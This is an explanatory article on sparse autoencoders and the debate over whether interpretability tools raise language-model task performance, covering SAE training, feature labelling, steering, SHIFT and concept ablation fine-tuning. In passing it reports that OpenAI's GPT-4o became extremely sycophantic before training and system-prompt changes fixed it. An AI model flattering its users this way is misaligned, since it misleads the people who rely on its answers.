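# Can Interpretability Tools Improve a Language Model's Task Performance?

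## Sparse autoencoders and three ways to use their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can name, called features. One feature might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to errors in computer code. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers built them to inspect models, but some have more recently reported that the features can also raise scores on downstream tasks, which have their own measures of success, such as competition mathematics or telling metaphors from literal phrases. Others have compared SAEs with simpler methods and found no additional gain.

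The claim that an SAE explains a model and the claim that using it raises the model's score are separate, and neither implies the other. An SAE explains a model if its features match something the model computes with and the names people give those features are right. But an engineer may have no way to act on a correct description of a feature, and a procedure that starts from a wrong description may still raise the score because of some other step. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count practical usefulness as one test of an explanation. Their stricter test is whether a tool is useful in a fair comparison with other methods, on realistic tasks that nobody picked to suit it. They wrote that attempts to meet this standard had not shown interpretability tools to be consistently useful.

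### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

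There is little reason to expect individual entries of such a vector to be interpretable in the residual stream. If we rotated the whole space and rotated the layers' weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so no single entry has a privileged meaning. Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, seem more likely to be interpretable, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. But most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

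The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced this effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

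A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features that share a space this way interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. A network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how far their toy results extend to real networks, and Sharkey and colleagues still list it as an open question whether superposition is true of language models or just a convenient way to think about them.

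### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form, in which an encoder turns an activation x into a strength for each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and offset for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, c is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

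Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each feature and is weighted by λ. Including the length ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate. SAE designs vary. In the Gemma Scope SAEs used in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, and each feature has a learned threshold below which its strength is zero.

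In an example small enough to work out by hand, activations have two entries and the SAE has three features, which stand for dates, city names and program code. The decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866), three vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same vectors, and every offset is zero.

A token that is purely a date gives x = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three encoder vectors are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which are interference, so the strengths are (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), exactly x. Strengths of (3, 1, 1) would rebuild the same vector, because the three directions sum to zero, but they incur a larger penalty. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the description that uses one feature. The first entry of the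 activation alone can't distinguish a city name from code, because it equals −1 when either has strength 2.

Now suppose a date and a city name occur together, each at strength 1. Then x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the SAE reconstructs x as (0.25, 0.433). It finds the right two features but at half their true strength, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Three directions in a plane overlap far more than thousands of directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the same kind of error occurs in both.

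Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. Most features had no close counterpart among the model's neurons. In a random sample, 82% of features had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons, both on inspection and on an automatic score. These results are decent evidence for the first claim, that SAE features are better to examine than neurons.

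However, the rebuilt activations missed up to 35% of the variance in the originals. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations with those rebuilt by an SAE of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder yields features without names. There can be millions of them, too many for people to name by hand, so another language model writes the names. This method goes back to 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used it on neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed an explainer model 40 short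 passages per feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a brief description. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million features.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the passages with the strongest activations tend to be specific but miss the feature's weaker activations, while labels based on passages drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths can be too broad to be informative.

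A language model also checks each label. In simulation scoring, a model is given only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Detection takes less compute because the model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. *SAGE* (2025) adds a test in which a model writes new sentences from the label and the researchers check whether those sentences activate the feature.

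All of these tests concern what activates a feature, which can differ from what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. They therefore also score labels by intervention, changing the feature while the model writes and checking whether the label fits the resulting text.

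Sharkey and colleagues insist that such descriptions are hypotheses until someone has validated them, and some have turned out to be wrong. For example, *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives a rough measure of how often poor labels matter. It trained a model to describe features and reviewed 100 of the model's answers that an automatic judge had scored at zero. It traced 43.5% of the errors to poor reference labels and only 27% to the model itself.

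A label can also correctly describe the text that activates a feature even if the feature misses other text on the same subject. Templeton and colleagues showed that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active, the text is almost always about the bridge. They found it harder to measure whether a feature responds whenever its subject comes up. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, using features that had labels about content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At one late layer, these features missed the same content 7.3% of the time in reworded English and 30.1% of the time in Serbian. Part of that gap comes from using English and Russian to pick the features, but that cannot explain why they missed Serbian in Cyrillic script more often than the same sentences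 in Latin script (34.6% against 25.6%). A related feature may have been active in place of the missing one, but Karne did not check this.

### Rewriting, steering and classifying

The least invasive way to use an SAE is to change the question and leave the model as it is. A researcher runs the question through the model, finds the features that activate most strongly on a symbol or word, and checks whether their labels fit its meaning. If a less-than sign mainly activates features for punctuation, the model may be misreading it, and a person or another language model can annotate or rewrite the question. Wang, Loakman and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics and metaphors in *Exploring Task Performance with Interpretable Models via Sparse Auto-Encoders*. The method depends entirely on the labels, because a wrong label can suggest a misreading that didn't happen or hide one that did.

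Steering changes the computation itself. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength. Activations differ in size between layers and models, so *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scales d to length 1 and multiplies it by the average length of the activations it is added to, which makes α a proportion of that average. Templeton and colleagues instead clamp the feature. They encode the activation, set the feature's strength to a chosen value t, decode, and add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. This is equivalent to h′ = h + (t − f(h))d, so it also adds a multiple of d, but the multiple varies from token to token.

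The hand-worked example shows why steering rarely changes only the intended feature. Adding the city direction with α = 2 to the date activation (2, 0) gives (1, 1.732). The encoder's output for city names is then 1, where one might expect 2, and its output for dates drops from 2 to 1.

Steering can change a model's behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers disagree about whether steering makes a model better at a task, and whether it does so more than a well-written prompt would.

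Features can serve as measurements for classifying text. In the simplest version, Jørgensen and Hansen compute the share of a text's tokens on which one feature is active, and assign the text to a category if that share passes a threshold. A fuller version, called an SAE probe, trains an ordinary classifier, such as logistic regression, on the strengths of many features at once. The natural alternative is a linear probe, which is the same classifier trained on the raw activations. Using features lets people see what the classifier relies on. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to find signs of machine-written text, and cites earlier work in which a feature for mentions of food safety predicted low restaurant ratings. A better probe improves the classifier's score but does not improve the language model's answers.

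### Baselines, controls and measures

A gain means little unless it is compared with a baseline, the simpler method a person would otherwise use. Examples include prompting the model for the desired behaviour, or steering it with a direction made without an SAE, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. The comparison is fair only if both methods get the same data and are tuned with similar care.

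A control helps find the cause of a result by keeping everything in the procedure except the part under test. For the rewriting method, one control would have the same language model rewrite the same number of questions, chosen at random instead of by their features. If the scores rise just as much, the features did not cause the gain. Karne's use of two Serbian scripts follows the same principle, because converting one script into the other changes the letters but not the language, wording or meaning.

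An out-of-distribution test checks whether a result holds on a different kind of data from that used to build or tune the method. Steering strengths and thresholds are easy to fit to one dataset by accident. Jørgensen and Hansen guarded against a milder form of this problem when matching features to topics on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four other forums out of the tuning.

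The choice between accuracy and F1 also matters. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 measures only how well a classifier finds one category. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category's items that the classifier flags). This equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

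If 10 of 100 sentences contain a metaphor, a classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 90% but an F1 of zero. A second classifier that finds 8 of the 10 metaphors and raises 9 false alarms has a lower accuracy, 89%, but it is more useful for finding metaphors, and its F1 is 16/27, or about 0.59. F1 also depends on how common the category is, a weakness that Jørgensen and Hansen correct for. If 50 of the 100 sentences contained a metaphor, the second classifier, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, would find 40, miss 10 and raise 5 false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.84.

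## The argument that understanding a model should make it better

If researchers know how a model computes its answers, they should be able to find what limits its performance and change it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defends this expectation against colleagues who doubt or dismiss the field. He wrote the essay for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability.

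One objection he answers is that interpretability is only analysis, so improving a model is by definition a different activity. He replies that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that people can also use to improve models directly. A sceptic who assigns the improvement to another field defines interpretability too narrowly. That definition may affect funding and reputation, but it doesn't change what the research can do.

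The other charge is that AI has advanced through better data, architectures, fine-tuning and inference, and interpretability does not seem prominent in any of these. Potts calls this unfair and lists counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of tracing a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. More recently, he says, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, and register tokens improved vision transformers. The original papers on induction heads and registers let us check how much each improvement owed to a finding about a model's internals.

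### Induction heads and state space models

Transformers contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Once a text has mentioned "Tim Rice", such a head makes "Rice" more likely whenever "Tim" appears again. A head in an earlier layer first adds a record of the preceding token to each token's activation. The induction head then finds a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and raises the probability of that token coming next.

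Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models became sharply better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and the researchers called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

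State space models require less computation than attention. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. In 2022 these models predicted text less well than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, using two small tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the first, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, it was given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and had to answer "2". A two-layer attention model solved both perfectly. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the marker task, where guessing gives 5%, and 86% and 78% on associative recall, where guessing gives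 25%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. In its simplest form it computes

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Here Q, K and V are three learned projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. SSM_shift is a short memory of the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is a memory that can last the whole sequence. Suppose a layer reads the pair "a 2". When "2" arrives, the short memory still holds "a", so the inner multiplication lets "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication lets "2" back out.

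H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. It also did better than the two older state space models on web text, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. H3 reached 21.0, against 24.0 for the better of the older models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. But the older state space model reached 19.8 when it too had two attention layers, so most of the hybrid's lead over the transformer did not depend on H3's design. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the largest hybrid averaged 56.8% without examples in the prompt, against 55.5% for the best transformer of its size.

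Potts's phrase "led to" overstates what interpretability contributed here. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces work on associative recall back to 1969, long before the discovery of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues gave engineers a reason to think that the task mattered for language, and so to use it as a test, but H3 does not copy the induction-head circuit.

The test was also too easy. When Arora and colleagues sorted the tokens of ordinary text by type, H3 nearly matched a transformer on most of them, with a perplexity of 12.60 against 12.45. On tokens that completed a rare word pair that had appeared earlier in the text, H3's perplexity was 6.75 and the transformer's was 2.16. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between transformers and models of H3's kind. The team therefore designed a harder version of associative recall,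 with several questions per sequence and a larger vocabulary.

The same team used the harder task to design Based, the other model on Potts's list. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model, which combines an approximation of attention that needs less computation, applied to the whole text, with exact attention over a short window. With 1.3 billion parameters, Based beat Mamba, a leading state space model, by an average of 6.2 points on three tasks that require recall. A transformer of similar size still did much better than both. On one of the three tasks, extracting information from documents, the transformer scored 73.2%, Based 24.4% and Mamba 12.9%.

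### Registers in vision transformers

The register example depends more directly on what researchers found inside the model. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that DINOv2, an image model from Meta, worked badly with a method that locates objects from a model's internal maps, although its predecessor had worked well. DINOv2's maps had stray bright spots in plain background areas. The researchers traced these spots to about 2% of the tokens, whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of the other tokens.

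They then trained linear probes on single tokens to see what information the long vectors held. Probes on these outlier tokens were worse than probes on ordinary tokens at predicting a patch's position (22.8% against 41.7%) but much better at predicting what the whole image showed. On a dataset of aircraft, a probe on one outlier token identified the type 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a probe on an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues inferred that large models learn which patches carry little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

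If so, giving the model spare tokens should make this reuse unnecessary. The team trained the models again with extra tokens, which they called registers. The long vectors disappeared from the image patches and appeared in the registers. In a model with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft about as well (71.1%) as a probe on an outlier in the same model without registers (73.3%). This is good evidence for the explanation, because the model could have left the register unused.

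The gains varied by task and model. Darcet and colleagues tested registers on DINOv2, on DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, and on OpenCLIP, which learns from captions:

| Measure, without → with registers | DeiT-III | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy (%) | 84.7 → 84.7 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the correct regions (%) | 38.9 → 39.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 46.6 → 47.9 |
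| Object discovery, images with an object correctly located (%) | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.8 → 37.1 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The large gains were all in object discovery, which uses the internal maps that the outliers had corrupted. Classification performance hardly changed. Burtsev and colleagues had already improved translation models in 2020 by adding similar memory tokens. The analysis of DINOv2 explained why such tokens would help a vision model, and on which tasks.

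### New designs and tools for existing models

In both examples, researchers learned something about one set of models and then trained new ones, which differs from using an SAE to raise an existing model's score. An insight that inspires an architecture has to prove useful only once, and people who use H3 never need to look for an induction head. A tool for an existing model has to reveal something useful for each new task or question, and its user could often write a better prompt instead. Neither example involved an SAE. The examples show that knowledge of internals can help engineers, which is a reason to try SAEs on downstream tasks but little evidence that they will work.

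Some work on registers comes closer to that use. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to imitate registers in a trained model by finding the neurons that create the outliers and editing their activations. As in steering, researchers use the finding to change an existing model.

Another objection is that Potts defines interpretability too broadly. He argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that this analysis is interpretability work even when it is informal and relies on intuition and trial and error. His example is position encodings, which tell a transformer the position of each token. Researchers studied the limits of early versions and designed better ones, which helped make today's long inputs possible. Under this definition, almost any careful look at a network's failures counts as interpretability,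 so the claim that interpretability improves models becomes very hard to refute. Sorting tokens by type, as Arora and colleagues did, would count, although it requires only the model's predictions.

Potts accepts that people may criticise particular techniques, but he sees very little room for arguing that interpretability itself is unhelpful. He also asks the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. His argument is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the whole field, but it doesn't support any particular technique, including SAEs.

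He uses a narrower definition when he discusses safety, where he says he still has no success story. His example is when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, found the causes by "free-form analysis", and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. By the standard he applied to architectures, that analysis would have been an interpretability success.

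### Concreteness and validation

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by researchers at universities and Google DeepMind. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

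They rate such work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that the findings could inform safety research to full implementation details. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action is useful. The register paper rates high on both. The induction-head paper rates low on both because it proposed no new architecture, even though others later used its findings.

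It is harder to establish that people would not have acted without the interpretability work. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, which lets the current token determine what the model keeps in memory. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) does give induction heads as one of two motivating tasks, but the other, a variant of an older copying task, exposes the same weakness in earlier state space models. Gu and Dao might well have reached the same design without the work on induction heads.

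Orgad and colleagues name several obstacles to actionable work:

- Journals and conferences accept papers for new methods alone, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering.
- Many papers do not say what anyone should do with their findings. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer raised this complaint about 21.8% of submissions.
- Experiments often use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token.
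- Comparisons with other approaches are often weak or missing.
- The methods require expertise and access to a model's weights, which companies usually withhold for their most capable models.

The weak comparisons matter most for claims about task performance. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. For instance, they ask whether steering with SAEs makes a model refuse requests more appropriately than a targeted prompt would. They acknowledge that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over such alternatives.

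Orgad and colleagues also discuss an opposing view from David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. The induction-head paper supports his view, since Fu and colleagues published H3 only nine months later. Orgad and colleagues agree that not all work has to be useful immediately, but want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible.

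### Improvement as a test of understanding

So far, improvement has been the goal of understanding, but the interpretability researcher Sam Marks treats it as a test of whether researchers have understood anything. He worries that an insight may be illusory, or true but unimportant. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, once looked convincing. But in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that one such technique produced equally convincing pictures for a network with random weights. The technique may have done little more than detect edges.

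Researchers can control for illusions they already know about, but new kinds of claims bring new ones. Marks therefore recommends testing an insight by using it to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. The problem can be a toy one, but its goal must not refer to interpretability. For example, the goal can be to make a model more honest, but not to find the circuit behind a behaviour. The method must also beat other methods with the same resources. If it uses examples of honest answers, researchers should compare it with methods that include putting those examples in a prompt and fine-tuning on them. An illusory insight should fail this test, and one that passes is less likely to be trivial.

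One of Marks's own projects shows that a pass can be provisional. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, but gender and profession were perfectly correlated in their labelled data. Their method, SHIFT, switched off SAE features that seemed related to gender. It beat the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that simply deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. He now worries that SHIFT is just an elaborate way of deleting words, and will until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion fails.

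The right comparison for SHIFT depends on whether the goal is a better classifier or a test of understanding. An engineer who wants a better profession classifier can collect biographies in which gender and profession do not coincide. Marks expects that this would easily beat SHIFT, which is reason enough for the engineer to collect new data instead. A test of understanding can fairly exclude new data, because it checks whether the features carry the information that their labels describe.

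An engineer can accept a higher score without knowing its cause, but a test of understanding must also identify the cause. The gains that Wang and colleagues report on mathematics and metaphors support the feature labels only if a control shows that the features caused them. A failure to improve the score does not show that the labels are wrong, since a prompt may already get the model to use the same information.

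## The argument that ordinary methods win where errors are visible

Marks wants interpretability researchers to work on practical problems, but he thinks many of the popular choices are bad. In 2025 he argued that if a problem is easy to see in a model's outputs, ordinary machine learning will probably solve it better. Competition mathematics and metaphor detection are problems of this kind. If he is right, features might still raise a model's score on them, but a simpler method would probably raise it at least as much.

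### Inputs, scores and training

The argument starts from the claim that developers want a model to behave in a certain way, and care how it does so only because that may affect what it does later. Marks illustrates this with two AI doctors, one that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time but fully interpretable. He thinks most people would choose the more accurate one.

He then distinguishes a model's behaviour from the computation that produces it. Anyone can measure a model's benchmark score, or check whether it makes a particular mistake, by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. It is much harder to tell this way whether the model made the mistake despite knowing how to solve the problem.

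Standard training needs suitable inputs and a signal that scores the model's outputs. The signal can come from labelled examples, expert demonstrations, or a person or program that grades answers. An optimiser then adjusts the network until it scores well. The field of machine learning is built around this procedure and is very good at it. Marks therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary method when a behaviour is easy to elicit and easy to detect. For example, some researchers use demonstrations of sycophancy to build a steering direction against it, but Marks expects ordinary methods to make better use of the same demonstrations.

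One of his own examples of a scoring signal is a set of answers to mathematics problems. A program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, so a developer can train the model on worked solutions or reward it for correct answers. Annotators have already labelled which phrases are metaphorical, and a developer can fine-tune on those labels or put a few labelled examples in a prompt. If a model misreads a less-than sign, as in the cases Wang and colleagues looked for, the features may show why the answer is wrong, but training can correct the error without anyone knowing the reason.

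Labels can mislead even on these two tasks. A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. A metaphor dataset may use certain verbs only figuratively, so a classifier that simply memorised those verbs would do well on any test from the same source. These are reasons to doubt particular datasets, but they don't make the two tasks hard to score in general.

Marks's conclusion also covers only techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, because he doesn't count anything else as interpretability. His definition excludes a linear probe used purely as a black-box classifier, even though the probe reads the model's activations, and it seems to exclude an SAE probe whose features nobody looks at. Linear probes often match or beat SAE probes, and by his definition those results are successes for ordinary methods. He doubts that people's understanding of a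 model's activations will raise scores, but he doesn't claim that the activations themselves are useless for this.

### When the training data contain a spurious cue

Marks makes an exception for problems where a structural obstacle hinders standard training. The people scoring outputs may be unable to tell good ones from bad ones, or the training data may lack the cases that matter. He describes a classifier meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, all the X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all those without it from another, so the classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart. The training data can't reveal this problem because the hospital is a spurious cue, one that predicts the label in that data but not in general.

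In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built a case like this for the SHIFT experiment. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The test data had equal numbers of each combination of profession and gender. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the tokens in a biography.

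The researchers first looked for the SAE features that mattered most to the classifier. They defined the effect of feature i on a biography x with the correct label y as

effectᵢ = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y | x)

Here C(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. An exact calculation would take a separate run for every feature, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which give how fast m changes with the feature's strength. They computed the gradient at ten values between zero and the feature's actual strength.

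This produced 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most strongly and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. Another responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature for words related to nursing, including "RN". They then set the 55 features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased data with those features still off.

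| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased training data, no changes | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons off, using balanced data to choose them | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features off, using balanced data to choose them | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
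| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Balanced training data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time. The original classifier's predictions matched it 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender. SHIFT with retraining removed nearly all of this dependence, and the resulting classifier was about as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data.

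The concept bottleneck was the main alternative that used no balanced data. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that most influenced gender predictions. Switching these off worked much worse than SHIFT. When they chose 55 features in the same way, the result matched SHIFT's overall accuracy but was less accurate on the worst group. This is good evidence that the researchers had correctly understood which features were about gender.

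The SHIFT result is weaker evidence that the task needed an SAE. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports a rerun that switched off only ten of the 55 features. These ten came from an SAE placed just after the embedding layer, which gives each token its initial vector. There, the model has not yet combined a token with its neighbours, so a feature can reflect only which token it is. Switching off these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, not far below SHIFT without retraining. Switching off the other 45 instead gave 84% and 58.5%.

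The same post reports that a linear probe trained on text without the gendered words, here pronouns and titles, reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining. However, this probe used an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues had. On their layer, a probe trained after the same deletion reached only 86.5%, and SHIFT might also have done better on a different layer. A probe on only the initial vectors of another language model reached 92.7% after the deletion, so the task hardly requires a language model.

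The post concludes that the task is too easy to be a good test of SHIFT, but that SHIFT may still be a good method. Marks agrees with the criticism but points out that deleting words requires already knowing what the cue is, while reading features might reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. The experiment only partly tests this advantage, because the researchers had put the cue there themselves.

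Other work has extended SHIFT to a task where deletion looks harder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model and adds Amazon reviews, which have both a product category and a rating. The words that reveal a product's category are much more varied than pronouns and titles. The paper scores each SAE by

S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

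where the three terms are the accuracy after the features are off, the accuracy of the biased classifier, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses the same score. It is useful for telling whether one SAE separates two concepts better than another. But a high score can't show that SHIFT beats a simpler method, because the formula contains no simpler method.

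In a medical example closer to practical use, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, while blocking selected SAE features. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data gave better results than standard fine-tuning, both in F1 and in a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Blocking the same number of features related to mortality lowered both scores. The gain therefore depended on which features were blocked, not merely on adding an SAE or restricting the model. As with the biographies, a demanding test would compare the method with standard fine-tuning on text already cleaned of the artifacts.

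### Concept ablation fine-tuning

SHIFT changes a classifier, but the same difficulty can arise when developers fine-tune a whole language model. The training data may teach the model something they want along with something they don't. In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues, including Marks, introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this purpose. While the model trains, CAFT removes from the residual stream the directions that represent an unwanted concept. The model then has to learn the task without using them. For a single direction d of length 1, removal means

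h′ = h − (h · d)d

This goes further than setting a feature's strength to zero. In the hand-worked example, the activation (2, 0) stood for a date and the feature for city names was inactive, so setting that feature to zero, as SHIFT does, would change nothing. Removing its whole direction, (−0.5, 0.866), changes the activation to (1.5, 0.866), and the SAE's reading for dates drops from 2 to 1.5. Removing an unwanted concept's direction can therefore weaken a useful concept that overlaps with it.

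According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests its own method against a modified version of CAFT, the original CAFT finds the directions by comparing activations before and after a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the task. Someone also has to decide which directions represent the unwanted concept.

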